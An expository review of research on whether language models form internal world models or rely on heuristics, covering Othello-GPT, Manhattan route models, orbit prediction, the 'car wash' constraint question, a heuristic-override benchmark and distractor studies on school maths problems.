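Even Othello-GPT doesn't rely on its internal board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares are left, most are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses both methods at once.

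### Local rules that compute the board

Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't work out the board as a person would, by replaying the game move by move, because a single pass goes through only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. In 2024, a team of interpretability researchers examined the model, and their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics, much like the one in the arithmetic studies, though they couldn't rule out that it also learned a compact algorithm.

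*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends that work and gives an example. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The four squares form a line from the edge to the centre, and the rule is right when the move on A4 captures the discs on B4 and C4. But the neuron doesn't check who owned those discs. If A4 was legal because of a capture in another direction, B4 or C4 may still belong to the player about to move, and the neuron marks it wrongly. Later layers correct the mistake, so the model needs more layers to settle the squares in these cases. The neuron covers only this line, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs other neurons.

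Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular square legal. Some respond only to the number of moves played. The move count is useful because corners and edges are rarely playable early on, but relying on it comes close to a shortcut, since the count itself doesn't make any move legal.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons whose trees matched a particular arrangement. On squares away from the centre, this cut the probability of the move to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that arrangement made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different arrangement did. The rules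 therefore matter, but the model could usually predict the move in other ways. Singh and colleagues also cite work on circuits that track changes of ownership over several moves and don't fit such rules.

Othello-GPT represents the board accurately, and it appears to compute much of that representation with heuristics. The two findings are compatible because partial rules can be exact when combined, as in arithmetic. Othello-GPT is close to exact, with an error rate of 0.01%, although an ordinary Othello program would make no illegal moves.

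### Manhattan routes and a stricter test

A language model's legal moves in a game are weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four variant in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are so rarely full.

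The main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

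The stricter test relies on the fact that two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, must allow the same continuations. The researchers had the model generate 30 continuations after one route and checked whether it would also accept them after the other. A model $m$ accepts a continuation $x_1 \dots x_k$ after a route $s$ if it gives every turn a probability above 1%:

$$m(x_j \mid s, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}) > 0.01 \quad \text{for every } j$$

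A model failed on a pair of routes if it rejected even one continuation. The researchers also tested whether the models distinguish between states, using continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. They ran both tests on Othello-GPT and on a version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games.

| Model and training data | Passes when the state is the same | Differences found between states |
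|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10% | 20% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 24% |
| Taxi, random walks | 50% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 27% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 100% |

The first test is strict. If a model wrongly rejected just one turn in 1,000, independently each time, 30 continuations of 40 turns each would all pass only about 30% of the time. A low score therefore doesn't mean the model treats most turns inconsistently. The test's strictness also makes Othello-GPT's 98% more impressive.

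Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route could not otherwise continue. The resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

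The researchers measured the more practical effect of detours by replacing some of the model's choices with random legal turns. Each turn had a fixed probability of being replaced, and the destination always remained reachable. They then counted the valid routes.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest-route model | Random-walk model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
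| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

When 75% of turns were replaced with the legal turn that the model ranked least likely, the random-walk model's score fell to 51%. Similarly, in Othello, with 10% of moves replaced at random, the model trained on championship games completed 5% of games without an illegal move, while the model trained on random games completed 97%.

Training only on efficient routes gives a model little training on what happens after a wrong turn. Random walks and random games cover these situations, which probably explains much of the difference. But the random-walk model also had about 30 times as many training routes and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-route model, which may also have contributed.

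### A good map, poorly used

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-walk model and, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disputed the claim that its map is incoherent. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could detect with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. When they changed the taxi's position, as represented in the model, to an intersection next to the destination, the model's next turn led to the destination in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

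To see whether the model also represents streets, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection, fed in a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of the streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The model also has what they call a goal compass, which favours turns towards the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

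Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to overlap between the model's representations of intersections. The model fits 4,516 intersection directions into 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation lies in just 244. Activity for one intersection therefore partly activates others. The signal for the true position is usually strong enough to outweigh this interference. Even when it isn't, the turn is often legal, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar directions.

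The signal for the taxi's true position becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 from its destination. Only 0.1% of training positions were like this, compared with 5.4% in the rides that the researchers generated to reproduce the map test. Random endpoints produced much longer trips than those in training, and repeated detours also led to these rare positions. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely, which is good evidence that the overlap causes the errors.

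Their results also change how to interpret the failed comparisons between equivalent routes. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the model represented the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 pairs failed the test because of difficult continuations later in the ride. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had raised a related concern, and chose test trips that don't require longer planning than the training routes. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models score better on equivalent routes and detours when trained to predict several turns at once.

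The evidence for a good internal map is strong for the random-walk model, but it doesn't necessarily extend to the shortest-route model, which was far more fragile. A good map doesn't help a passenger if the model still sends them down a street that doesn't exist, but knowing whether the map is good affects how to fix the model. The random-walk model needs a more reliable way to keep track of its position, whereas a model with a bad map would benefit from more facts about Manhattan.

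### Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

A model may represent a state well enough for one task without being able to use it for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton later explained them by a force that also governs many other things:

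$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Their method, the inductive-bias probe, tests how a model generalises from a little new data. They created 100 small datasets in which the answer depended only on the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared its answers on new orbits with those of a reference program that had direct access to the state. A model that had organised its knowledge around that state should have given similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave different answers for very similar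 states and similar answers for very different ones.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model further to predict the force itself, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the reference program's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

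The formulas look bizarre partly because the search could combine only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They show that the predictions follow no simple law of force, but they don't show that the model calculates cosines of masses. The test also requires information that the orbits barely contain, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its mass. The researchers reduced this problem by supplying two true force values from every test orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the resulting formula was still wrong.

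The Othello version of the probe gave a more mixed result. The researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained copies of an Othello model on a few examples, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than a transformer without Othello training (0.71). It was also more likely to confuse different boards if they allowed the same next moves. Othello training did help with another new task, judging which colour had more discs, where it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%.

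### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit model's failure partly on how it received the positions. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. The model therefore began training with no information about which bins were next to each other, and it never fully learned this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained tokens with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a model can't calculate distances or forces without accurate positions.

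The researchers therefore trained transformers directly on the numerical coordinates, adding noise to past positions so that the models learned to correct small errors. The models' internal representations depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, reaching about 0.999 for the force.

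This makes sense because for a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

A model given only the last two positions lacks the acceleration $\vec a$, which gravity determines, but a model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue it. The ellipse method predicted later positions more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise, so predictive accuracy alone did not favor Newton's account.

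The retest used a simpler world, with one fixed sun of constant mass. Its evidence for ellipses and forces comes from linear probes, not from edits to the models' activity. It makes a strong case that tokenisation and context length affect what a model learns, but it doesn't show that the two-position model could apply Newton's law to a new kind of problem. The retest also weakens the contrast between a true world model and mere heuristics, because an ellipse is a correct and compact description of an orbit.

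### What may carry over to chatbots

Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots available in 2024 on puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the complete arrangement. Other tests used two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, so the model should have allowed the same further statements after both. GPT-4 passed only 21% of these tests, which means it often judged the same situation inconsistently.

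Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law on request, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

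It is less certain how far the small models' internal mechanisms carry over to chatbots, which learn from far more varied text and can write down the state of a game after every move instead of working it out in one pass. The lesson about testing carries over more easily. A model that scores well on ordinary cases may still fail after an unusual sequence of events.

### How to tell a world model from a set of rules

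Finding heuristics inside a model doesn't rule out a world model, since Othello-GPT seems to build one from them. The important question is whether the model's predictions depend on a shared representation of the state. If they do, one edit to that representation should change every prediction that depends on the edited fact and no others. Suppose a researcher removes one street from a route planner's internal map. A planner that uses the map should redirect every trip that would have used that street. But if the planner has only a collection of separate rules, the street may appear in hundreds of them, and the researcher would have to find and change each one.

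When a model's internals can't be inspected, the best substitute is to look for differences in history that shouldn't affect its predictions but do. Random examples may miss them, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search deliberately for legal chess sequences that lead a model to predict an illegal move. One such sequence proves that the model's rules are incomplete, but not that it lacks an internal board, since the taxi model made illegal turns despite having a good map.

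A world model can also be adequate for some questions but not others. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to reproduce the whole board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. Such a board is good enough for choosing legal moves, but it could give the wrong answer about who is ahead.

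## The car wash question and unstated constraints

The random-walk taxi model had a good map of Manhattan but didn't always use it well. Chatbots giving everyday advice may similarly have a relevant fact and answer as if they didn't. The best-known example is a question that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, trace to a Mastodon user who put it to four leading assistants in February 2026. The user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. All four assistants recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

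The question spread quickly. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes two main camps in the reaction. One camp, the sceptics, thought the failures confirmed that AI isn't so intelligent after all.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, ran a larger test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Over ten further attempts, five models were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 were right sometimes and 33 were never right. For nearly all the wrong answers, the models gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

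Some correct answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's model Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeat runs it made the same argument but concluded "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash would require driving the car in, but still recommended walking.

Some people get the question wrong too. Of 10,000 people who answered it online, 71.5% correctly chose "drive", about the same rate as GPT-5, which was right in seven of ten runs. The respondents only had to click one of two buttons and had little reason to think for long, so the figure is a baseline for quick answers.

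"Walk if it's close" is a heuristic in the sense used here rather than a pure shortcut, because a short distance is normally a good reason to walk. The rule fails when the trip's purpose requires the car, which the reader has to infer from the question.

### How distance moves the answer

Li and colleagues (a different team from the Othello researchers) wanted to know what the models were responding to. They used seven open models: five Qwen models from Alibaba and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They didn't let the models write an explanation. They appended a marker for the final answer and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two options at that point:

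$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. A score of 2.2, for example, means that the model gives "walk" nine times the probability of "drive".

The researchers then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible choice depends on distance. If a model had inferred that the car must be at the car wash, its car wash curve would be flat across distances and always on the driving side. Instead, every car wash curve had the same S-shape as the coffee shop curve, and the constraint only shifted it towards driving.

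Qwen3.5-27B had the largest shift among the six models in the paper's first version, an average of 13.4 points. It still favoured walking at 10 metres, with a score of 2.4, and switched to driving at about one kilometre. At five kilometres it therefore gives the right answer about the car wash, but it would also recommend driving that distance to get coffee.

The results for GPT-OSS-120B show why counting correct answers isn't enough. The model favoured driving to the car wash in this test, so judged by accuracy alone, it would appear to have taken the constraint into account. But its score still depended on distance in the same way as before, and the curve was just low enough to stay on the driving side. When Wunderlich asked the same model for a choice with a reason, it answered "drive" in only one run out of ten, so its preference didn't hold when the format changed.

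The first version of the paper also measured how much each part of the question matters. The researchers separately replaced the distance and the goal with their opposites and compared the effects on the score. Changing the distance had 8.7 to 38 times the effect of changing the goal. Within the goal, words about washing pulled Qwen3-4B weakly towards driving, while "car" and "vehicle" pulled it towards walking. Li and colleagues think this looks more like associations with single words than an understanding of what the trip is for.

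These results are behavioural. The test requires an immediate answer, but several of these models normally write out their reasoning first and might do better if allowed to.

### From one question to 500

A single question can't show how general the problem is, so the researchers wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark. The prompts combine four tempting rules (choose whatever is nearest, fastest, cheapest or most suitable by name) with five kinds of constraint. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times. They gave the right answer 61.5% of the time when the constraint was that something had to be present, and 82–93% for each of the other four kinds.

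The first version of the paper used a stricter measure, which counted a prompt as solved only if all ten answers were right. Presence was the hardest constraint by that measure too.

| Constraint | Example | Prompts solved ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 44.4% |
| Procedure | The shop has already closed | 52.9% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 62.6% |
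| Validity | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 67.0% |
| Capability | One person can't carry a sofa | 71.6% |

No model solved more than 75% of the prompts by this standard. Chance explains only part of the gap between the two measures, although the first version attributed the gap to it. DeepSeek R1 gave the right answer 83.1% of the time and solved 64.2% of the prompts. If it had been equally likely to fail on every prompt, it would have solved only about 16% ($0.831^{10}$). Its errors must be concentrated on certain prompts, as they would be if something in those prompts caused them.

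The models didn't always follow distance. When the researchers repeated the distance sweep with a sofa to transport, the models favored the correct answer however short the trip was. This is likely because carrying a sofa alone is impossible, whereas walking to a car wash is possible, and a model has to connect the action with the goal to see that it is useless.

Stronger cues did not reliably produce more errors. The models solved 62.8% of prompts with a strong cue, 56.2% with a medium one and 59.6% with a weak one. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the cue and the constraint compete and the stronger one wins. Li and colleagues suggest that the models often fail to bring up the constraint in the first place.

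A lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. The share of solved prompts was 59.2% without small hints, such as emphasising "my car" in the request, and 74.5% with them. Emphasis adds no information about car washes, so a model that answers correctly because of it must already have had the relevant fact.

### Caution without understanding

High accuracy on such prompts can also be misleading. A model that always chose the more cautious option, such as driving, hiring movers or going to the specialist, would satisfy every constraint without identifying any of them. To rule this out, the revised paper uses 100 minimal pairs that differ in whether the constraint holds. For example, walking is fine if the user only wants to pick up a gift card from the car wash.

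The researchers measure whether a model tells the two apart by its selectivity:

$$S = P(\text{cautious action} \mid \text{constraint holds}) - P(\text{cautious action} \mid \text{constraint does not hold})$$

The cautious action is the one the constraint would require, such as driving. A model that is always cautious scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and a model that always follows the cue scores $0 - 0 = 0$. Only a model that changes its answer when the constraint is removed can score close to 1.

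A pool of 22 trained annotators chose between the options in each scenario, and the researchers rewrote or dropped scenarios that failed this check. In July 2026, ten models answered every prompt seven times. Each response had to pick one of two options, so a simple program could identify the choice.

| | Cautious when the constraint holds | Cautious when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
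| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it was cautious in 18% of the cases that didn't call for caution, so its selectivity is $1.00 - 0.18 = 0.82$. GPT-5.4 erred in both directions. Its most common answer changed correctly in 63 of the 100 pairs, stayed cautious in 29 and followed the cue in 8. It failed to respect constraints only in scenarios involving presence, where it was right 47% of the time, compared with 100% on the rest.

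The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios, so the best models may match or outperform people. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card, but someone who walks to the car wash to wash their car has to go back for it.

The new test corrected an earlier conclusion about GPT-OSS-120B. In the first version, the model was one of two that did better without the constraint, which the researchers took as a sign of genuine reasoning. In the July test, it was right 87% of the time with the constraint and 76% without, so it favoured the cautious answer, as the other nine models did.

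Stating the constraint outright helped the weaker models a great deal. Adding a sentence with this information (for instance, that a couch is far too heavy to carry) raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. A neutral sentence in the same place made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the stated constraint.

### Asking the model to think first

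If models fail to bring up the constraint, one possible remedy is to ask them to look for it. In the first version of the paper, an instruction to list the necessary conditions before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 88.0% and Llama 4 Scout's from 70.3% to 79.3%, but did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The revised version tested whether such instructions improve selectivity. The three instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold, and to break the goal down into the steps or resources it requires. Testing each instruction on four models gave twelve comparisons. Only one showed an improvement that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The instruction to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041.

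The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, and listing the conditions lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.044, but neither drop was significant after the correction. A fourth instruction, outside the twelve comparisons, was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 much more cautious when no constraint applied and lowered its selectivity by 0.311.

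Each instruction had only one wording, so other wordings might work better. In an experiment that Li and colleagues cite, for example, a structured prompt raised one model's accuracy on the car wash question from 30% to 85%. But that question has a constraint, so accuracy on it would also rise if the prompt made the model more cautious in general.

### Encoding the constraint and using it

In a companion paper, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) examine the internal activity of two of the models. They argue that the constraint is present in that activity but doesn't reliably affect the decision. All three also worked on *The Model Says Walk*, so the companion paper isn't independent confirmation. It uses a set of 100 scenarios that predates the one the annotators checked.

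The researchers trained linear probes on the vector at each prompt's last token to tell prompts with the constraint from prompts without it. On scenarios left out of training, the probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy was high across many layers.

This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it is less clear that the difference is the constraint itself. Prompts without a constraint might, for example, mention small objects or simple errands more often, and a probe could learn to recognise those. Testing on unseen scenarios rules out memorised wording but not this kind of pattern.

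The probes' output was only weakly related to the models' choices. At the layers where the probes worked best, the correlation between their output and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.125 in Qwen3-14B and 0.224 in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.30 in advance for concluding that the models were using the information.

They then used activation patching, copying the vector at the last token from a run on a prompt that stated the constraint into the run on the original prompt. They measured the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of the right answer against the tempting one, in units called nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

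| Model and prompt | Odds before | Odds after | Change in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, constraint implied | 4 to 1 | 2,400 to 1 | +6.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, constraint removed | 5 to 1 | 2 to 1 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint implied | 1.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint removed | 1.05 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | +0.03 |

The patch had a large effect in Qwen3-14B. It copies the whole vector, which may already contain the finished answer, as in the arithmetic repairs. A copied answer should have affected the prompts without a constraint just as strongly, but those changed by less than one nat on average, although an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. Qwen3-14B also favoured the right answer on average before the patch, so "repair" describes only some of the cases.

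The same patch had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the model represents the constraint but that the part that produces the decision doesn't use it. That may be true, but the failed patch is weak evidence for it. They changed only one position at one layer, and they acknowledge that patching several layers might work. GPT-OSS-20B also normally reasons in writing before it answers, so its decision may not have formed by the end of the prompt, where they applied the patch.

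Having a fact and using it are therefore probably different, but the best evidence for this comes from models' behaviour. Emphasis alone can restore the right answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the decisive fact while recommending the opposite of what it implied. The evidence from inside the models covers two models and supports a clear repair in only one.

### A grader with the wrong note

The companion paper also reports that every instruction to reason first made models far too cautious, and that switching on extended thinking did the same. These claims depend on how the researchers graded the answers. They used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to grade all 208,000 answers with the grading prompt from the first paper.

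That prompt gives the judge a description of the constraint. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues kept the description in the prompt but removed the constraint from the question. In the car wash example, the judge would read that the user wants a gift card and that the assistant correctly recommends walking, along with a note that the car must be present. The judge in this check, GPT-5.4, marked 95 of 96 such correct answers as wrong. With a neutral grading prompt, it agreed with the simple program on all 480 answers in the sample.

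The companion paper doesn't specify which note its judge received for these questions, so it isn't certain to have the same fault, though the results suggest it does. Four models appear in both papers with an instruction to think step by step, and the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost on questions without a constraint.

| Model | Li, Krishnan and Padman, graded by a model | Li and colleagues, graded by a program |
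|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.4 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7 | −0.5 |

The scenarios and the answer format also differed, but those differences seem unlikely to account for gaps of this size.

The results on thinking time also include a drop in accuracy that more thinking can't explain. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions without a constraint was 76% in the main test but only 17–20% in the test of thinking time. The model always writes out its reasoning and has no setting for how long it thinks, so the researchers' setting had no effect on it. The same table lists an impossible accuracy of −2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

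The claims about prompting and thinking time are therefore doubtful until someone grades the answers again. The probing and patching results don't depend on the judge, because they come directly from the models' activity and probabilities.

Grading was a smaller problem for the 500-prompt test, where the judge's note indicated when the constraint was absent. Two people regraded 300 answers and agreed with the judge 89.7% of the time on average, but only 86.8% and 74.7% of the time on questions without a constraint. The first version reported almost perfect agreement.

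### Other questions of the same kind

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) covers a wider range of everyday traps, with 100 questions in 20 categories. Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and the much older GPT-4o got 39.7%.

The models averaged 40.0% on questions with constraints like the one in the car wash question, which were among the hardest. One example is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairs. Questions about what someone could see from a given position were equally hard. The models did better, at 60.8%, when the tempting answer relied on a broken device, such as searching online for help with a dead internet connection. They did best on questions about exponential growth (95.0%), perhaps because classic puzzles about it are common in training data.

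The pattern agrees with the finding that presence is especially difficult, but the details are uncertain. Each category has only five questions. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals imply three, which would mean 15 answers per model in each category. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score on physical constraints by 13.3 points and lowered Claude's by 6.7. If each score is based on 15 answers, GPT-5.4's changed by two answers and Claude's by one.

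Tang also had no human baseline. Three of the questions never got a correct answer from any model, and without human answers it's hard to know whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are unclear.

### Newer models and a famous question

Newer models seem to handle the original question well. Opper asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all four said to drive. Claude and GPT-5.5 explained that walking would leave the car behind. This is a clear change from Opper's undated poll, *I want to wash my car*, in which 36 of 49 votes were for walking. All four models predate the releases of autumn 2026.

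However, the question is now too well known to be a good test. In another of Opper's polls, Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly and cited the AI car wash test and its explanation of why models get it wrong.

Li and colleagues found that, on the 16 new presence scenarios in the July test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. These scenarios are much less famous than the car wash question, so the best models' success on them is harder to attribute to memory.

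## Familiar problems with one detail changed

Unlike the car wash question, which leaves the decisive fact unstated, the problems in this section state everything that matters, but they closely resemble problems that are common in training data. The suspected shortcut is to recognise the form of a known problem and give its usual answer or apply its usual procedure. This normally works because most questions that look like a known problem are that problem. It fails when someone has changed the detail the solution depends on.

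Famous riddles make the predicted error easy to see.

| Original riddle | Usual answer | Changed detail | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash kills a father and injures his son. The surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." | The surgeon is the boy's mother | The question says that the surgeon is the boy's father and that the mother died | The father |
| Monty Hall: a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to show a goat. Should you switch? | Yes, switching wins 2/3 of the time | The host opens one of the other doors at random and happens to show a goat | It makes no difference |
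| A farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others | Seven crossings | The farmer only needs to take the goat across | One crossing |

The change to Monty Hall is the least obvious. A host who picks at random always shows a goat if your door has the car, but only half the time if it doesn't. Once a goat has appeared, the probability that your door has the car is therefore

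$$\frac{\frac13 \cdot 1}{\frac13 \cdot 1 + \frac23 \cdot \frac12} = \frac12$$

Many people would get this version wrong too, so a model's answer of 2/3 would be weak evidence of a shortcut. "The mother" would be a much stranger answer to the changed surgeon riddle, though the model might have treated the change as the user's mistake and answered the original riddle.

### Irrelevant sentences in school maths

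The first large counts of these errors used school maths problems and models that are now obsolete. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of more than 8,000 word problems, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. One problem asks for the age of Jessica, who is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

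OpenAI's code-davinci-002, writing out its steps, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, compared with 80.7% when it was unrelated.

Some errors are hard to defend as reasonable readings of the question. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the researchers added that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. With a different style of prompt, it applied the 10 months to Maria's soap and answered $960.

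Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy only to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the model could solve nearly all of them, but the extra sentence made it unreliable. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant information still affected both the steps models chose and their arithmetic, and that training on problems with strong distractions helped.

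### GSM-Symbolic and the kiwis

The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each question has an extra clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, all of which wrote out their steps.

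In their main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. How many does he have? Small kiwis still count, so the answer is

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190$$

Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models a word problem in which a boy picks 190 kiwis, five of them smaller than average, and asked how many he has. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In school problems, a phrase like "but five of them were" usually introduces something to subtract, such as rotten fruit. The researchers also often saw models multiply when a problem mentioned a "discount", whatever the context.

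The table gives the results for seven of the models, as average percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added | Points lost to the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 20.4 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
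| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

(The published results contain some apparent copying errors. For five other models, the base and chat versions have identical averages and spreads on the new questions.)

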